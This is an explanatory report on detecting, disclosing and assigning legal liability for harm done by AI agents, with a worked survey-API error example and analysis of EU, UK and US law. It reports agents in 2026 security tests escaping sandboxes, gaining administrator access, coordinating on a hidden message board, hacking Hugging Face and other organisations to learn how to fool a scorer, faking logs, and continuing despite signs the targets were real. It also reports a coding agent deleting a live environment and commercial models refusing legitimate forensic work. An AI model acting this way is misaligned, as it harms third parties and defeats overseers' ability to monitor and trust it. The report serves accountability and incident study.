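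Running services under a named person's authority becomes harder when an agent works across several institutions, each with its own accounts and rules. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that identity and delegated authority are the most frequently cited obstacle to connecting agents with scientific facilities. An agent must be able to act for a scientist at another laboratory without holding a powerful credential that lasts for months. Their two-year roadmap from July 2026 sets a shared system of agent identity and governance as a goal for the second year.

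## Detecting, attributing and disclosing harm done by agents

A log that names both the person and the agent helps only once somebody suspects a problem. In the survey example, the first sign might be an email from a researcher asking why the figure fell from 12.0% to 10.4%. An engineer at the institute would have to trace the change to the agent and to Moreau, who approved it. The institute would then need to tell the three research groups, work out why its tests had missed the error, correct the figure, and publish an account of what happened.

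Any of these steps can fail even if the others go well. An engineer might find the cause in ten minutes and still be unable to contact the people affected, because anyone can call a public API without leaving an address. People who do hear about the error need to know whether it reached their own work. This invented notice would tell them:

```
Correction: health survey API, 3 December 2026

Wrong figure    10.4% of respondents tested positive
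Right figure    12.0%
Period          16 November, 23:42 UTC, to 2 December, 09:15 UTC
Cause           our AI agent's update dropped 1,000 people with no postcode
To check        search your saved results for 10.4%, or rerun any analysis
                that fetched the figure in this period
```

The most detailed public records of these steps concern agents that broke into other organisations' computers during security tests in 2026. The investigators had to answer the same questions they would face after a less dramatic failure, such as a bad data-cleaning rule.

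### Two investigations of the same intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way around the restriction and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face is a service that hosts AI models and datasets for many researchers.

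OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, and leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, so they took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

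OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The evidence was spread across teams, and apparently nobody with the authority to halt the tests had put it together.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days. Its monitoring system uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, and its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. On 16 July the company reported the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model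 the system used. It had also informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on the package service, which at first seemed unrelated to the intrusion.

The two companies linked the breach to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it had caused the breach.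 OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

The agents had used other people's credentials, so Hugging Face could not have traced them to OpenAI from the account names in its records. The match was possible only because both companies had kept detailed evidence and were willing to compare it. If OpenAI had cancelled the credentials quietly, or if its alert had never come, Hugging Face might still be looking for the attacker.

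### Disclosure in stages, and a request for repair

OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) identified one of the models and explained that the agents had been trying to find solutions to their test. It did not mention the warnings in May and June. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted enough detail for others to learn from the incident. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a transcript, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to explore.

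Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to make amends by providing $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences and by releasing the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026)). Both requests would have benefited others besides Hugging Face. OpenAI had already given Hugging Face's security team special access to its models.

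By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August in a 37-page report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The report largely met Delangue's second request. OpenAI's accompanying summary does not mention the $100 million.

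Five weeks is a long time for people who run similar systems to wait, although an early account can be wrong, as Anthropic later found. If the people writing OpenAI's July announcement knew that staff had seen disallowed internet access in May, they could have reported it without waiting to learn how every step of the attack worked. Whether they knew is not public.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

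OpenAI also let three outside investigators spend six days at the company: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, who had posted the list of questions five days before the parties agreed terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI's July announcement had instead described agents hunting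 for test solutions.

The investigators found that the agents had tampered with some of the logs. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. In a passage of its report about cheating in training and testing, OpenAI says that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or different logs, but they are hard to reconcile as written. An institute that expects to investigate its own agent should keep the log where the agent cannot alter it.

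The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied, but weren't confident that they would have detected a lie.

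The terms also limited the investigators to seven questions agreed with OpenAI, nearly all about the models and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could describe the terms and say whether important material was missing. As a result, outsiders examined why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but only OpenAI examined the more important question for accountability, which is why its staff had let the tests continue after the warnings.

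A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if necessary. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. In its work at OpenAI, METR could not run the models or study their training data.

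The investigation was still worth having, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's own explanation of its agents' motives. OpenAI invited the team back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300, which led to substantial revisions.

### Anthropic's search for incidents nobody had reported

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. On 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April, in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the contractor that had built the test environments. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents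 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything.

In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI detected the harm quickly, but removing the package didn't identify who made it or alert the people who had already run it. For that information, they depended on Anthropic finding the transcript.

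The public record of this case still contains few details. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) lists Anthropic as the developer, Anthropic and Irregular as deployers, and the harmed companies as unidentified. Its editors used 30 July as the incident date because Anthropic had not disclosed the actual date, so readers cannot calculate from the entry how long the victims were unaware of the incident.

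The first review also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests that had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The original count of three incidents therefore applied only to the transcripts that the first search covered. An institute checking an agent's past changes should likewise publish what it searched along with what it found.

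### Who was at fault, and how Anthropic's answer changed

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It wrote that neither company had known about the connection and that either could have caught it by checking the network or reading the logs. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

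Irregular at first said only that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). On 17 August it published a review that attributed the incidents to "human oversight", meaning a mistake (Johnson, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, 2026).

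Anthropic was generous to share the blame, but its account did not establish which company was supposed to check the connection before a test began. At the end of August, it asked outside testers to accept that duty explicitly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, make sure the task can be solved, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the agents as they work. If another test machine turns out to be connected, it should be much clearer who was responsible for noticing.

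Anthropic also changed its assessment of the models. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. The models had repeatedly written that they believed the systems were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this.

By September it no longer did. Anthropic had taken the model that uploaded the package and rerun it from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements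 about their beliefs.

This revision affects who is responsible. If the fault lay only in the network settings, the main failure was in how Anthropic and Irregular ran the test. If the model would have attacked despite good evidence that its targets were real, Anthropic is also at fault as the company that trained it. Mo's warning that an agent's explanation may not reflect how it acted applies here, and even the agent's developer was misled for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a news story about the September assessment, still repeated the first version, saying that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it".

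METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The terms look broader than those at OpenAI, with an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

### How long the harm went unnoticed

| Case | Who detected it | Days to notice | Who investigated | What the companies withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
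| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI later found its agents' activity separately | About 2 for Hugging Face; 9 before OpenAI made the link | Both companies, with outside security firms; METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour | Some details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model; most of the agents' raw reasoning |
| Malicious package on PyPI | PyPI removed it; Anthropic traced it | Under 1 for PyPI; unknown for Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular; METR has agreed to | The date and the victims' names |
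| Anthropic's other two July disclosures | Anthropic | 85 to 114 for the earliest of the three July cases | Anthropic and Irregular; METR has agreed to | Exact dates, victims' names and full transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic | 182 to 242 | Anthropic, in a preliminary review; METR has agreed to | Exact date and victims' names |

The ranges reflect the fact that Anthropic gave only the months of the earliest and the fourth incidents.

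Anthropic and OpenAI took far longer to detect the incidents than to notify the victims. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after it found the July incidents, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the breach. A rule requiring notice within a day would have alerted Anthropic's victims about two days sooner, which matters to a company whose passwords an agent has taken. Better monitoring could have alerted them months sooner. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that estimate after using knowledge of the incident to tune the system, which may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

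PyPI and Hugging Face both had automated systems scanning for malicious activity, which helps explain why they noticed so soon. Those systems would not flag a wrong survey percentage, so an error like the one in the survey API is more likely to be found the way Anthropic's fourth incident was, when people went through old records for another reason.

### An outage during routine work

An agent can also break a service while doing an ordinary job. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their spending. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment.

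Amazon replied that the interruption had affected one service in one region of mainland China, and that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon then required a second person to review access to live systems.

The permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon both made and operated the agent, so it was responsible either way. But by calling the cause user error, Amazon shifted attention away from a product it sells and onto one of its engineers, much as Elish would predict. If another company had made the agent, whether the user or the agent was blamed might have decided who paid for the outage.

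### Blameless reviews and the demand for consequences

In its July account, Anthropic described its approach as part of a "blameless postmortem culture". A postmortem is a written review of a failure, and in a blameless one the reviewers ask what made a mistake possible instead of who deserves punishment. Many engineers favour this method because the people who know most about a failure often contributed to it, and they will say less if they could lose their jobs for being honest.

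In June, OpenAI's on-call responders advised letting the test continue. That advice looks bad in hindsight, and it would have been easy to blame them, but OpenAI instead changed the rule they work under. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was to let the test run unless they had a reason to stop it, and replacing the responders would have left that default in place for their successors.

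But a blameless review is an arrangement among colleagues, and Hugging Face never agreed to it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's announcement was primarily a publicity exercise and secondarily an admission of fault. He said elsewhere that if he had committed the same hack, lawyers would have written his statement. In terms of Bovens's definition of accountability, OpenAI explained its conduct, but others imposed few consequences on it. OpenAI did pause some of its training and keep its largest planned run on hold, at considerable cost, but it decided for itself how long those measures would last.

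The best argument against harsher treatment is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Nobody outside Anthropic had traced any of its four incidents to the company, and it could probably have kept them secret. If searching 141,006 runs leads to a large fine, the next company may decide not to search. Wijk and colleagues admit they had a similar worry, that a harsh report would make developers less willing to invite investigators. This influenced how they drafted and edited their report, though they stand by its conclusions.

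Companies should still face consequences, but these need to be chosen carefully. Penalizing companies for every incident they report would discourage them from looking for incidents, while penalizing them for failing to keep logs, ignoring an alert or delaying notice to a victim would give them a reason to look. Repairing the damage is a separate matter, because a victim's costs are the same whether or not the company was honest about causing them.

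The institute could apply the same distinction to Moreau, who approved the faulty figure four seconds after seeing the request. It should not dismiss Moreau for admitting to not having read the request, since that admission would lead it to redesign the approval screen. The institute should still help the three research groups redo their work, and tell the health authority that it may have funded too few clinic places.

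## Legal liability when an agent-built tool fails

The institute in the survey example could choose to help the three research groups redo their work. If it refused, the groups would need a legal claim. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and a mistake alone doesn't create one. A claimant must identify a defendant who owed them a duty, and must have suffered a kind of loss that the law recognises.

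SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In the taskforce's view, an AI agent can't be a defendant because AI has no legal personality, so it can't owe duties or incur liability. The taskforce also says that no one is vicariously liable for an AI system. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

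If an employee had carelessly deleted the 1,000 records, the research groups could have relied on that rule. Because an agent deleted them, the groups would have to find a careless person behind the agent, such as the engineer who set its permissions or Moreau, who approved the figure in four seconds. The institute would then be liable for that person's carelessness.

### Contract, negligence and product liability

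A contract claim is usually the best way to recover lost money. The claimant must prove that the other side made a promise, broke it and caused a loss that both could have foreseen. If the API's contract promised figures based on the complete survey, returning 10.4% would break it, and the customer wouldn't have to prove carelessness. In many commercial situations, the chain of contracts matters more than any other area of law, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. But a contract protects only its parties, and suppliers often cap what they will pay. The coding agents' terms of service, for example, mostly leave the user responsible for the output.

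A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused the harm. The log of the faulty update would help prove the second point, because it shows that nobody compared the number of records. The duty is harder to establish because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury or property damage.

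English law makes an exception for some careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a careless reference for one of its clients. The House of Lords accepted that someone who supplies information can owe a duty to a person who relies on it. It limited that duty in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), holding that investors who had relied on a company's audited accounts to buy its shares could not sue the auditors, who had not prepared the accounts for that purpose. The users of a public API seem more like those investors than like the agency, since the institute may not know who they are or how they are using the figure.

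Under product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. In exchange, the law covers fewer kinds of damage.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle if the harm is a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss | Most users have no contract, and many contracts cap the payment |
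| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting harm | Courts rarely find a duty to strangers who only lost money |
| Product liability | A defect, a recognised kind of damage, and a link between them | Lost money and professional data don't count |

### How far an "as is" licence protects its author

Most open-source software is licensed "as is", without any warranty, and the licence states that the authors are not liable for damage. Such a disclaimer is usually effective against a user who has lost only money. It can even prevent a duty of care from arising, as in *Hedley Byrne*, where an advertising agency lost its case because a bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

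A software licence's disclaimer of liability can't bind someone who never accepted the licence, such as a patient whose hospital used the software. National laws also forbid some disclaimers. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In Germany, nobody can exclude liability in advance for deliberate harm, so no licence would have protected Jia Tan, who deliberately put the back door into xz, under German law. The GNU General Public License allows for such laws by limiting its disclaimer to what the applicable law permits.

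German law also gives volunteers some protection that doesn't depend on the licence. Someone who makes a gift is generally liable only for intent or gross negligence, and lawyers often treat free software as a gift. A volunteer who overlooked the missing postcodes would probably not be liable in Germany, even without a disclaimer.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products and explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", but a correction included that day as well, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

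Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The survey error ended on 2 December 2026, a week before the new rules start to apply, so they would not cover it. Suppose instead that the institute launches the API in 2027 and the agent makes the same mistake.

Only human beings can claim for their injuries or losses under the Directive. Others may bring the claim for them or take it over, as a health insurer might after paying for a patient's treatment. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim for its own losses against OpenAI under the Directive, even if a similar break-in happened next year.

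The damage must be of one of three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

Someone who suffers such damage can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages, but cannot claim for purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

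These limits exclude most of what goes wrong in research. If a defective agent wiped a doctoral student's laptop, destroying three years of measurements and the family photographs, the student could claim for the photographs but not for the measurements, which were for work. If the photographs were also in a free online backup, the student would probably have no claim for them either.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a program that is useless but safe is not defective. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after release. The introduction to the Directive adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for injuries, because manufacturers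 can no longer be excused on the grounds that they didn't control what the machine learned.

### How the Directive eases proof

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive provides help. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that people can easily understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

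- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

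Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the Directive does not define "plausibility" or "excessive difficulty". It also notes that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. As a law firm that advises businesses, Jones Day has reason to emphasise their risks, but judges will have to define the two terms.

The duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant has, so an institute that kept no record of its agent's actions would have little to hand over. But if another law requires the product to keep a log, a missing log counts as a breach of a safety rule and the court will presume a defect. Even where no law requires a log, an institute without one would struggle to rebut the claimant's version of events.

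A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would not help the institute, because counting the records would have revealed the error. Finland doesn't allow the defence. A manufacturer also can't argue that the product was safe when first released if the manufacturer's own update made it unsafe.

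If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the companies' liability, but the injured person's own fault may. Claims expire three years after the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. In any case, they expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years after it for injuries that are slow to appear.

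### Free software, source code and information

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting code in a public repository does not make the supply commercial. If a company builds a volunteer's package into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that package. So if somebody sold clinic-planner, the seller would be liable for an injury caused by a fault in survey-clean, two levels further down.

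Information isn't a product either, and the introduction to the Directive treats "the mere source code of software" as information. KI Codex, drawing on a 2024 article by Raphael Brenner, distinguishes source code from software that a machine can execute, and counts only the executable software as a product. An AI system's output is also not a product, though a wrong output can be a symptom of defective software. The survey case involves all three, because the agent wrote source code, the API executed it, and the users received a number as output.

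It is doubtful whether an injury that results from someone reading that number would count as damage caused by the software. The closest decision from the EU's Court of Justice is *Krone* (2021), under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a painful skin reaction. The court decided that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was separate from the printed paper.

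An American court made a similar distinction in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and then picking and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted them with navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might qualify as a product.

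A survey figure falls somewhere between the encyclopedia and the chart. When a planner reads 10.4% in a table and decides what to do, the figure is more like the newspaper's advice. If a program fetched the wrong dose for a patient from an API and sent it straight to an infusion pump, it would be much harder to argue that the patient had received only information. The new Directive refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", which arguably supports a claim in both cases. No court has yet ruled on that wording, because the Directive does not apply until next week.

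### Which countries have passed the law

A directive tells EU countries what their laws must achieve, and each country must then pass its own law. Until it does, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. In August 2026, Reed Smith found the following:

| Progress by August 2026 | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 3 | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
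| Draft law prepared | 12 | Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | 7 | France, Ireland, Austria |
| No known public progress | 5 | Spain, Portugal, Greece |

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new law will apply from 9 December. Like the Directive, the law exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. Other countries may also have finished since August, but it would be surprising if all 27 met the deadline.

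Countries are not supposed to make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except where it lets them, but some drafts may do so anyway. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for how great a claimant's difficulties must be to trigger the last presumption. An injured person might therefore win in Sweden with evidence that would not be enough in Germany.

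The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, still uses its own 1987 law, which usually covers software only when it is part of a physical product. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposed extending that law to software and AI systems, including downloads, and compensating people for lost data. The public can comment until 14 January 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member country. It requires manufacturers to secure products with digital elements, including software, and to fix vulnerabilities in them. Its main sanctions are fines and orders to withdraw products, and it does not itself give victims compensation.

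Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For other severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market.

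If the attack on LiteLLM had happened six months later, the company that makes LiteLLM would probably have had to send the first warning within a day of discovering the attack. The survey error would not trigger any such report, because although the API returned a wrong number, nobody broke into it and it gave attackers no way in.

The Act does not cover volunteers who make free software outside commercial activity. It creates a separate role, the open-source steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, typically foundations that look after major projects. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, but it can't be fined for breaking these rules. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a foundation can coordinate repairs but rarely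 has the money or control of a software company.

A laboratory may find it hard to tell which category it belongs to, especially if it gives away a package but charges for support. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance, which the Act required, on free software and on processing on a manufacturer's remote servers. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists that guidance and the new reporting duties among the quarter's main developments.

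Once the Act's security requirements apply in full, an injured person seeking compensation can ask the court to presume that a product was defective if they show that it violated a relevant requirement. An institute that sells an agent-built tool with a known security hole could then face both a fine and a lawsuit.

### California's law and the proposals in Congress

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that others were at fault.

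If the institute were in California, it couldn't defend itself against a claim by arguing that its agent had decided alone to drop the records. But the law that bars this defense creates no new right to compensation. A research group would still need to show that the institute owed it a duty and that a court can award damages for wasted work.

US courts also disagree about when software is a product. In an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc notes that two states differed on whether the same online gambling app was a product. Duffourc also argues that the usual test for a defect fits AI badly. The test depends on a fault in the product's condition, such as a cracked wheel, while an AI system's harm comes from how it behaves.

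*Design questions in the software liability debate* (Messieh, 2024) describes a decades-old policy debate over liability for insecure software, which revived after the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy mentioned the idea. The break-ins of 2026 have added to the pressure. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

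The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which had no contract with OpenAI covering an attack and may have trouble proving who was careless. It would help the three research groups less, because the survey agent did its assigned cleaning job badly, and a court might not consider that an action against anyone. If the bill became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

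### The AI Act's exemption for research

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is investigating the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month.

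Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any fine would go into public funds, so the organisations whose systems the agents entered would still have to bring their own claims for compensation.

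Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The companies' agents were taking security tests when they broke out, so the exemption appears to apply.

The same provision, however, ends "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion," and the agents reached computers belonging to real organisations. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to keep the agents inside one. On a literal reading, a company that plans a test on the open internet must follow the rules, but one that lets its agents out by accident need not. It is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted that result. The exemption is also harder to claim for any model that was already on sale when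 the company tested it.

The dispute has revived interest in the AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims by companies, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Alex Agius Saliba, a socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

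Kokalari is right that Europe has many rules for AI, but most of them cover how companies should behave, not who pays when they fail. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this gap with another member of Parliament, Brando Benifei, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use an AI system.

### Who could recover what in the survey case

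Suppose the health authority serves 200,000 people and needs one clinic place for every 100 patients. The correct figure of 12.0% gives 24,000 patients, who need 240 places. The authority used 10.4%, so it planned for 20,800 patients and funded 208 places.

The authority must now open the missing 32 places at short notice, for €25,000 each instead of the usual €20,000. It can't claim the full €800,000, because it would have spent €640,000 on those places anyway. Its loss is the difference:

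32 × (€25,000 − €20,000) = €160,000

Suppose also that each of the three research groups spent €9,000 redoing its work, and that some patients became more seriously ill while waiting for a place. The damages each group or patient could recover depend on who supplied the figure.

| Who lost | From a volunteer's free tool | From a university's free service | From a company's paid API |
|---|---|---|---|
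| Research group, €9,000 | Almost certainly nothing | Probably nothing | Something, up to the contract's limit |
| Health authority, €160,000 | Almost certainly nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless it was the customer |
| Patient who became more ill | Probably nothing | Perhaps, but with great difficulty | Perhaps, but with great difficulty |

In the first version, a volunteer publishes the cleaning code as an open-source package and the groups run it themselves. The Directive exempts the volunteer, and the licence disclaims any other liability. An injured patient never agreed to the licence, but would still have to persuade a court that an unpaid programmer owed a duty of care to the patients of a health authority the programmer had never heard of.

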